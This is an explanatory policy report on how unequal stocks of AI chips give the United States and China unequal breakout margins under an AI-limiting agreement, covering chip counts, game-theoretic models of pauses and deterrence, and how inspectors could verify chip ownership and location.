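# Narrowing unequal AI breakout margins: asymmetric caps, chip build-downs and consolidation of computing power

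## Why AI breakout margins are unequal

A party to an agreement limiting the development of artificial intelligence (AI) could abandon it, openly or in secret, and gain a decisive lead before the others can react. This is an old problem in arms control, where specialists call it a breakout. How fast a state could break out depends largely on how many AI chips it controls. Of the two states that matter most, the United States has roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China. A US breakout would therefore take much less time than a Chinese one, and China would have far less time to notice and respond. Ideas for narrowing the gap include setting tighter limits on the stronger state, destroying chips, and moving chips to places where no state can use them alone.

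### What AI chips do

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. The usual yardstick is the H100, which the American company Nvidia brought out in 2022. To add up chips of different makes, the research group Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations that each chip can perform by the figure for the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is a rough one. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 of an H100, yet its large memory bandwidth may make it the better chip for running a finished model, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

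Developers need chips for training, research and inference. In training, a cluster of chips works for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers that make up a model. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Research takes chips because developers test ideas in many smaller experiments before they commit to a large run. Inference means running the finished model for its users, and every answer takes computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025. Over that year, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference and research and training combined. In 2024, most of its computing for research and training went to experiments rather than final training runs.

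AI systems now do some of this research themselves, which makes chips a substitute for scientists. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to "virtual employees", whose number depends on the computing power a country has to run them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) treats the use of AI to build better AI as a spectrum. It ranges from tasks such as writing code, which AI has done in the laboratories for years, to models building their successors without any human help, which Rhodium's analysts think is not yet possible but may be close. A large stock of chips would therefore give a state in a hurry both bigger training runs and more artificial researchers to prepare them. The state would not have to build anything first, since it could reassign chips from paying customers to research.

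Agreements target computing power because outsiders have some hope of counting chips, which are physical objects, draw a lot of electricity and come from a very narrow supply chain. Algorithms and data are harder to track because they cost almost nothing to copy. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the logic chips. Hardware controls weaken over time because, as algorithms improve, the same capability takes fewer chips, and a smaller illegal facility is harder to find.

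### Breakout time and breakout margin

Breakout time is the time a party needs, from the start of a violation, to reach the capability that the agreement was meant to prevent. Detection time is how long the other parties take to discover the violation. They then need more time to do something about it, whether by sanctions, sabotage or a crash programme of their own. The breakout margin is what remains of the breakout time once detection and response are subtracted:

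breakout margin = breakout time − (detection time + response time)

Suppose that two states, North and South, agree not to build AI above a certain level, and that reaching that level would take one million H100-equivalents working for a year, or 12 million chip-months. North has 4 million chips and South has 400,000, so North could finish in three months, while South would need 30. Suppose each also needs two months to detect a violation by the other and four months to respond. North's breakout margin is 3 − 6 = −3 months, so it would have the forbidden system three months before South could stop it. South's margin is 30 − 6 = 24 months, so North could detect a violation late, debate its response for a year and still stop South in time.

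Both states have signed the same agreement and admit the same inspectors, but only North gets real protection from it. Better inspection would not narrow the gap between their margins. If detection took one month instead of two, both margins would grow by a month and the difference would still be 27 months, because it comes entirely from the chips. An open breakout, in which a state announces that it is leaving, removes detection time from the calculation and also leaves the difference unchanged.

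The example simplifies by assuming that ten times the chips means ten times the speed. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and extra chips do not shorten that wait by much. The real gap in breakout times may therefore be smaller than the gap in chips. It is hard to say how much smaller, and the answer may change as AI takes over more of the research.

### Who holds the chips

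The fullest public count runs to the end of 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it covers about 20.2 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to named companies and attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller firms or unidentified owners. Epoch AI estimates that five American "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total.

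China's stock has grown quickly, though more slowly than the world's. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* gives a slightly higher figure of 1.16 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, nearly five times the roughly 244,000 they had at the start of 2024. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about elevenfold over two years, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. At that pace the world total would pass 60 million H100-equivalents before the end of 2026, so the shares in the 2025 count are a better guide to the present than the totals.

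China can also use chips that do not appear in this count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk tried to include both and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents within China's reach, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 |
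| Imported legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

A companion article reached nearly the same total by working backwards from what China's models would need for training and use. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates involve a lot of guesswork.

Smuggling is among the hardest parts to estimate. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to a US Senate committee in favour of stricter export controls, cites a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents drew 1.9 gigawatts, and at that rate 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million, more than all the Chinese-owned chips in the official count. The conversion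 is rough, since newer chips do more work per watt. Even this would leave China far behind, and Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

### Owner, location and user

Rented chips raise a different problem, because a chip's owner, location and user can be in three different countries. Feith describes Chinese companies that rent time on chips in Southeast Asia, the Middle East or Virginia. No chip crosses a border, but most of the benefit still goes to China. The biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. If an American company owns such a cluster and a Chinese company rents it, a register of owners would list it as American and a map would show it in Malaysia, but the models trained on it would be Chinese.

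Most American chips are in the United States. Phillips Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on US soil in May 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is there. The size of the American lead depends on what is compared. The ratios below for the end of 2025 come from dividing one published estimate by another.

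| What the ratio compares | Date | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing capacity (RAND) | May 2025 | about 10 to 1 |
| Chips owned by the five hyperscalers and by Chinese companies (Epoch AI) | end of 2025 | about 13 to 1 |
| Chips located in each country (IFP, ChinaTalk) | end of 2025 | about 8 to 1 |
| Chips located in the US and all chips within China's reach (IFP, ChinaTalk) | end of 2025 | about 5 to 1 |
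| Chips installed in the US and all chips available to Chinese firms (Rhodium) | 2027, forecast | 6 or 7 to 1; 12 to 1 with strict export controls |

Ten to one is a fair round number for the whole set. Which ratio matters depends on whether the breakout is open or secret. In an open breakout, the chips' location probably matters most, because a government can seize or switch off chips on its own soil. A Chinese company renting chips in Virginia would lose them on the first day. In a secret breakout, who uses the chips matters more, because rented chips could be used for forbidden work until somebody noticed. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That objection looks weak when the whole cluster is in one place, because the chips then exchange data with each other and their distance from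 Beijing hardly matters. Law may be the more serious obstacle. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese AI developers renting American computing power in overseas data centres, which should shrink this part of China's supply if the department enforces it.

### Annual output

The gap in new chips is wider than the gap in existing ones. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000 and Amazon 221,000. Together they shipped 33 times as many as China's largest maker, Huawei, which shipped 132,000. For 2026, Feith cites an IFP estimate of 6.89 million units of Nvidia's newer B300 chip, or their equivalent, for the United States and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to 1.

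Later figures suggest that this is too high. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) cites a count by the market research firm IDC, in which Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026. ChinaTalk rates Huawei's two main models at about a third and about three-quarters of an H100, so those shipments equal between 190,000 and 440,000 H100-equivalents. IFP's range for the entire year is only 155,000 to 400,000, if a B300 equals about 2.5 H100s, as its close relative the B200 does. Doubling the half-year figure gives an American lead of between 20 to 1 and 45 to 1. Including other Chinese makers would lower it a little further, since Huawei accounts for just over three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's count.

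American companies design and sell the AI chips counted as American output, but TSMC makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. An American breakout that lasted long enough to need new chips would depend on foreign supplies.

Because the difference in output is so large, the American lead in installed chips tends to grow unless many of the new chips go to Chinese users. Rhodium forecasts that the lead would fall to between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 by 2030 if Washington let Chinese firms rent computing power through American hyperscalers. Under strict controls, it could reach 17 to 1, or drop to 5 to 1 if China's own factories did very well. An agreement signed in 2027 might therefore start from a quite different imbalance than one signed in 2030.

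### Two proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, while researchers look for a safe way to design it. The central rule, according to MIRI's *Summary*, is that the United States and China, and later other states, would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. By 2025 about 30 models had been trained with more than ten times that much computation, so the treaty would halt all frontier training.

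The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, a year-by-year scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) offer as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than it would otherwise arrive in their scenario, and to use the time to make AI safe. Computing power would keep growing under joint US-Chinese monitoring. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two states would set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together, at the same rate.

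## What equal margins would mean, and whether equality makes a deal safer

"Equal" could mean four things in an AI agreement. The two sides could own the same number of chips, need the same time to break out, or have the same breakout margin. Their margins could also stay unequal, provided both were long enough for the other side to react. A deal can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

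### Four kinds of equality

Equal numbers of chips give equal breakout times only if both sides get the same results from each chip. Suppose North and South, the imaginary states from the earlier example, each keep 400,000 chips, but South's algorithms need twice as much computation to reach the forbidden capability. North could break out in 30 months, while South would take 60. South would need 800,000 chips to match North.

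Equal breakout times do not give equal margins if one side is harder to watch. Suppose both states need 30 months to break out and four months to respond, but South would notice a Northern violation in two months and North would take eight to notice a Southern one. The margin against a Northern breakout is then 24 months, and the margin against a Southern one is 18. To make the margins equal, South would have to lengthen its breakout time to 36 months by cutting its stock to about 333,000 chips. A secretive state might therefore have to accept fewer chips than an open one.

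The next table returns to the original assumptions: a breakout takes 12 million chip-months, detection takes two months and response takes four.

| Arrangement | North's chips | South's chips | North's margin | South's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 million | 400,000 | −3 months | 24 months |
| Equal, South raised to North's level | 4 million | 4 million | −3 months | −3 months |
| Equal, North cut to South's level | 400,000 | 400,000 | 24 months | 24 months |
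| Unequal, but long enough for both | 1 million | 400,000 | 6 months | 24 months |

Raising South to North's level makes the two states equal, but neither can then stop the other. Cutting North by three-quarters instead leaves each state with at least six months to spare, although they remain unequal.

The margin has to be more than zero, since estimates of detection and response times will often be wrong. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses construction times to answer a related question, how much notice a state should give before it leaves an agreement that caps training runs. The notice is meant to guard against an outside state that has just obtained enough chips for a run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. That is fairly short,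 since 72% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements were longer. It may be too short for a breakout by a member, whose data centres are already running.

### Calculating breakout time

For a single training run, the breakout time follows from the amount of computation and the speed of the chips:

breakout time = FLOP required ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

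Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it delivers in practice; the rest is lost while chips wait for data or for each other. At 40% utilization, a million chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each (roughly that of an H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training) perform 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. They would finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take about 289 days.

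Breakout time depends heavily on the target. MIRI's draft treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth the size of the run in this example. A million chips would reach that limit in 42 minutes and 100,000 chips in seven hours, both too fast for anyone to intervene. Negotiators who want a useful breakout time have to measure the time needed to reach a dangerous capability rather than the time to the first illegal run.

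The formula also leaves out any research needed before the training run, which extra chips speed up less than proportionally. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, so ten times the chips would give about 3.2 times the pace. If a state with a million chips needed six months of research before starting the run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a state with 100,000 chips would need 19 months. Adding the training run brings the totals to about 7 and 28.5 months, so the state with a tenth of the chips would take about four times as long.

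Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the number of chips, and nobody seems to have measured this well. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open question how long a state would need to reach a given capability from different starting points. If the square root is about right, cutting chips slows research less than proportionally. A state that gave up three-quarters of its chips would take only twice as long to do the same research.

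A limit on the size of training runs would not remove the research advantage of having more chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *Part III* of their study of hardware controls on AI chips that a state with more chips could use them to run AI systems that look for better algorithms. Better algorithms would give that state a more capable model from a training run of the permitted size.

### The argument for equality

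The case for narrowing the gap has three premises. The first is that a large gap tempts the stronger side to break the deal, because it would probably win the race that followed. The second is that the weaker side fears the gap and may break the deal first to avoid being caught unprepared. The third is that a deal under both pressures will not last as long as a deal between equals.

#### The stronger side's temptation

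Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to work out when a state would stay in an agreement. They set the value of staying in at 1 and count both losing the race and a catastrophe, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI, as 0. A state then has no reason to defect as long as

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning after defecting first < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the deal, and a race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, the deal is stable as long as the defector's chance of winning stays below 74%. Having more chips raises that chance, so a large gap adds to the temptation to defect.

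Fear of catastrophe can still keep a leader in the deal. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would stay in if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. If it put that chance above one in three, the formula implies that even certain victory would not be worth the risk. Aarne and Petrie accept that such results are unrealistic, because a state that was sure to win could slow down, take precautions and still win.

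A second model points the other way. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a frontrunner and a laggard each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Racing improves a state's odds but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. The question is how bad a catastrophe would have to be, relative to the benefit of winning safely, before a state preferred to pause alongside a pausing rival. With the winner taking everything and little uncertainty about the technology, their equations give the following thresholds:

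| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both pause | Frontrunner pauses if catastrophe is | Laggard pauses if catastrophe is |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good | at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good |
| 88% | of any size | at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good |

A wide gap removes the frontrunner's temptation altogether and more than doubles the laggard's threshold.

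The two models disagree because they assume different things about what a deal does to the leader. In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing means developing AI slowly and safely, and somebody still wins in the end, probably the frontrunner even if it pauses. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the deal preserves the existing balance of power, so the leader gives up a victory it could have had. A large gap is therefore most tempting when the agreement takes away the victory the leader could have gained from it. MIRI's treaty, which would halt all frontier training, looks closer to Aarne and Petrie's model.

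#### The weaker side's fear

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. These were individuals playing a stylised game, so the result is only weak evidence about governments.

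The laggards in the experiment and in the model of Roussel and colleagues take risks because they can still catch up. A state with a tenth of its rival's chips may have no hope of doing so. South, with a margin of 24 months, would gain little by defecting first. But fear could still undermine the agreement in other ways. Aarne and Petrie worry that states that are militarily strong but falling behind in AI may feel pressed to use their armed forces while they still have the advantage. A frightened state might also secretly stockpile chips or refuse to sign.

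Some of this fear probably comes from the weaker side not knowing what the stronger side can do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh, who modelled two firms advancing towards a safety threshold and found that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slow pace. Roussel and colleagues conjecture the opposite, that a moratorium would be easier to sustain if each side were unsure how far ahead or behind it was, but they did not model this. If Fudenberg and Koh are right and their result carries over from firms to states, inspections could somewhat reassure a weaker state without changing the number of chips.

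### Gan's model of a pause

Gan's model bears most directly on whether equality makes a deal last longer. In the model, a leader and a follower agree to pause. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months, so under the square-root rule research capacity doubles every year.

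The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that reach it from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is

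catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month and a is the speed of the follower's own research. In the full model the follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, twice its original lag. Gan took the 18 months, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project and chose the rates of research and diffusion to fit them. The 12 months are therefore an input to the model and not a finding.

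During the 36-month pause, both countries stop capability research, continue safety research and keep adding chips. The danger is that the follower secretly keeps doing capability research. Gan defines the response window as the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The leader must detect the violation within this window, and the time left after detection is the breakout margin.

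The window shrinks as the pause goes on, even though the gap in capability stays the same, because a secret programme that starts later has more chips to work with. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two years.

#### The price of deterrence

Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Each outcome has a value for each country: 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a secret breakout that goes unanswered, 1.0 for an open race, and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. If inspectors would uncover a violation at an average rate of m per month, they catch a cheat within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A country caught cheating ends up in the open race. Cheating does not pay if

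m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Since mutual restraint is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 a month. Dividing 0.383 by this rate gives the shortest window in which monitoring can deter cheating, about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the deal raises it.

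Deterrence in this sense requires only a 32% chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time, because a country that is caught loses so much. A follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government would need far more monitoring to protect itself if deterrence failed.

The date moves a good deal when the assumptions change. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest of the baseline alone.

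| Change from the baseline | Cooperation can hold until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |

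Matched safety research helps by making restraint more valuable. In Gan's simulation, it lowers the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32%, and Gan applies the same reduction to the 10% risk assumed in the game. With cheaper monitoring, the game covers the period up to month 31.8. From then on, the pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up. Plan A's pause would last five years, far beyond the baseline date.

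#### Closer rivals

In Gan's model, cooperation gets harder when the follower has more chips, which is the opposite of what we would expect if equality made a deal safer. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and an agreement cannot start at the baseline cost. It can start at half that cost, because a window of about 3.5 months is then enough.

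Gan changes two things at once in this comparison, since the stronger follower has more computing power and also gets no help from diffusion. Computing power accounts for most of the difference in catch-up time. Without diffusion, Gan's equation gives 11.3 months for a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power and 4.4 months for one with the same amount.

A lead in capability can make up for a rival's extra chips. If there is again no diffusion, a pause can begin only if the leader is at least 4.9 months ahead of a follower with a quarter of its computing power, 7.3 months ahead of one with half, or 11.6 months ahead of one with the same amount. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On these numbers, the United States could enter a pause if China had a quarter as much computing power, but not quite if China had half as much.

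If countries are equal in capability as well as chips, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so an agreement between them works only if a small lead is useless. If a breakout becomes decisive after six months' worth of full-speed progress, cooperation never starts. If it takes 12 months' worth, cooperation can hold until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

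These results are evidence against reaching equality by letting the follower grow, but not against reaching it by cutting the leader's chips. While the frontier is halted, it doesn't move regardless of how many chips the leader owns, so cutting them would not help the follower catch up. The cut would lengthen the leader's breakout time, which Gan's baseline fixes at 12 months. If the leader gave up three-quarters of its chips, by the same equations its breakout time would rise to about 19 months. With fewer chips, the leader might also be slower to recover if it caught the follower cheating.

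Equality helps in one respect even in this model. Gan's baseline assumes that each country would get half of the control in an open race. If the leader expected 55%, the follower would have less to gain from restraint, and cooperation would end in month 10.8. At 60%, it would end in month 2.9. A lead in chips could plausibly give the leader such an advantage, so a large gap may both allow more time to catch a cheating follower and give the follower more reason to cheat. Gan does not link the two effects, and it is unclear which would be larger.

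#### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. No evidence shows how much a government values survival or strategic control, and the cost of monitoring is just as uncertain. The model also leaves out false alarms and renegotiation, and it treats the growth of computing power as fixed in advance.

The fixed 12-month window for a breakout by the leader is a serious limitation, because the other side has most reason to fear a breakout by the state with more chips. If that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, the baseline date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4. Gan also counts the follower's breakout as a success once the follower passes the frozen frontier, but in the simulation a leader that waited out the full pause would still reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout would therefore matter only if a temporary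 lead were useful in itself.

The scenario behind the calibration puts the risk of catastrophe in a full-speed race between the two countries at 80%, compared with 40% in the game. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart is not believable until safety research has made a race less deadly. At this level of risk, cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

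The direction of the results seems more reliable than the dates. With capabilities frozen, the more chips the follower has, the less time there is to stop it, however much the governments value winning. This window shrinks because computing power grows during the pause. An agreement that also froze the number of chips would remove that cause, although better algorithms could still shorten the window.

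### When equality matters and when length does

Nuclear strategists have argued over what happens when all sides are equal and every margin is short. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, considered a world in which all the nuclear powers had disarmed and were equal at zero. Each could rebuild its weapons quickly, and whoever got the first few could threaten or attack the rest. Schelling expected states to keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and called the result "a nervous world". His argument depends on how many weapons a state could produce and how soon, which is close to the idea of breakout time.

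The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation disputed the conclusion in a reply, arguing that the urge to strike first is not obviously irresistible and that a disarmed world would be far more stable than Schelling suggested, even in a crisis. No group of nuclear powers has ever tried disarming, so the question remains open. Schelling's worry may apply more strongly to AI, because a state with idle or commercial chips already has most of what it needs for a breakout.

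Equality is therefore a poor goal if it comes from shortening the longer margin. It helps when it comes from lengthening the shorter one, or when the weaker state would not sign a deal, or stay in it, on visibly worse terms. As long as either margin is negative, lengthening it matters more than making the two equal. Cutting North from 4 million chips to 1 million raises its margin from −3 months to 6, which gives South the time it lacked to stop a breakout. The further cut to 400,000 makes the two margins equal, but in practice it mostly protects against mistaken estimates. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a breakout, North's margin would fall to zero with 1 million chips but would still be nine months with 400,000.

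## Counting the chips: what ownership by a few companies makes possible

Any agreement to limit, destroy or move chips needs a count that both sides trust, and the count has to be most accurate for the side with fewer chips. In the earlier example, North has 4 million chips, South has 400,000, and a breakout needs 12 million chip-months. If each side also had 200,000 hidden chips outside the declared sites, North's breakout time would drop from 3 months to about 2.9, and South's from 30 months to 20. If an agreement then cut North to 400,000 declared chips, North's hidden chips would also shorten its breakout time from 30 months to 20. Deep cuts therefore require a more accurate count than shallow ones.

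### How to build the count

Declarations would come first. On an agreed date, every company and government agency with more than a set number of AI chips would report how many it had, which models they were and where it kept them. Inspectors would compare these reports with the sales records of designers such as Nvidia and the production records of foundries such as TSMC. The rest is subtraction:

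unexplained chips = chips produced − chips retired − chips confirmed at declared sites

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a register of chip locations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, proposes phasing the agreement in gradually and describes several ways to locate existing chips.

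Inspectors could check the declarations against electricity use. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. From the year's additions, Epoch AI worked out that each H100 or similar chip needed about 1,470 watts, including its share of the server and the network. A site with 100 megawatts for computing could therefore run about 68,000 H100s. It could run only about 48,000 of the newer B200s, which need 2,080 watts each, but they would have the computing power of about 120,000 H100s. Inspectors would therefore have to know the chip model as well as the wattage, and a meter would not detect chips that were switched off.

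Satellite images can confirm that a declared site exists and roughly how much cooling it has, but inspectors have to visit to find out what is inside. In March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues over an alleged scheme to divert Nvidia chips to China. According to *AI Chip Smuggling* by BISI, a British think tank, the accused allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. Inspectors could guard against dummies by opening servers at random. If 5% of a site's servers were dummies, an inspector who opened 59 servers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. If 1% were dummies, the inspector would have to open about 300 for the same chance.

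Even honest records can leave a large discrepancy. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a double count of some of Oracle's chips, which had inflated Epoch AI's estimate of the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The error was almost as large as the stock that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners. Inspectors with access to company accounts should be more accurate, but they would still have to count chips in warehouses and on ships. At the end of 2025 Nvidia alone had $21 billion of unsold or undelivered inventory, equal to about 30% of a recent quarter's sales.

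### How Epoch AI estimated ownership

Counting the chips would be much harder if ownership were spread evenly. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in late 2025.

Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI worked mostly from financial figures. It estimated Nvidia's total chip sales from the company's revenue and average prices. Nvidia has said several times that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share. Epoch AI adjusted those shares to match Nvidia's statements and each buyer's capital spending, raising Meta's 2025 share from about 11% to 13%, for instance. It also added 3 to 6% to the hyperscalers' chip counts, because large buyers pay less per chip. It counted all the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves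 as belonging to those companies, which helps explain why the five companies own about 60% of Nvidia's chips but 71% of the total.

The resulting figures for the end of 2025 are roughly as follows.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese owners, as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
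| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 17% |

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to named companies (the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI). These are estimates of purchases, and nobody has checked them against the machines. But the estimate for CoreWeave passes two rough tests. It implies 2025 revenue of $4.93 billion, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. Another data centre's ratio of computing power to electricity implies that CoreWeave has installed 734,000 H100-equivalents, 6% below Epoch AI's figure of 781,000.

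### What concentrated ownership makes easier

Inspectors could cover more than three-quarters of the world's AI computing power by auditing seven American companies. Large companies already keep asset registers for their accountants and pay metered electricity bills. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, report an estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that their owners could declare. They say the verification hardware would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

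Supporters of regulation also argue that the paperwork would be ordinary. *Astral Codex Ten*'s *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's rules to the American system for potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories that make these drugs and pharmacies that buy them have to register with the government and submit to inspections, and most people hardly notice. The comparison seems fair for domestic regulation but is less helpful for an arms agreement, because pharmacies don't have to let a rival country inspect them.

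The biggest owners also seem to pose less of a smuggling risk. Epoch AI found that most smuggled chips appear to pass through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. In its estimates, it assumes that none of the chips credited to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI ended up in mainland China. If this is right, inspectors could check the largest owners with routine audits and spend most of their effort on the remaining quarter of the world's chips.

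### What ownership records leave out

An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify sites containing about 15% of the world's AI computing power. That is about 3 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the computing power it could trace to named companies. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and a wider search would find more. An outsider would depend on the owners for the locations of the rest.

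Owners also rent chips to many customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power. Even when a laboratory belongs to the chip owner, its share is hard to determine. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind was using between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because it is unclear how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, outside customers and its other products. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses American chips without better information about cloud companies' customers. It recommends a "Know Your Customer" scheme, similar to banks' identity checks.

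Much less information is available about China. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a single group and assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, which may be wrong. Researchers have studied some individual sites. For example, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But there is no Chinese equivalent of Nvidia's detailed statements about its customers that could be used to check the national total. From public records alone, China could count American chips more accurately than the United States could count Chinese ones. An agreement would need China to give access to its companies' records, and the United States would want some way to verify them.

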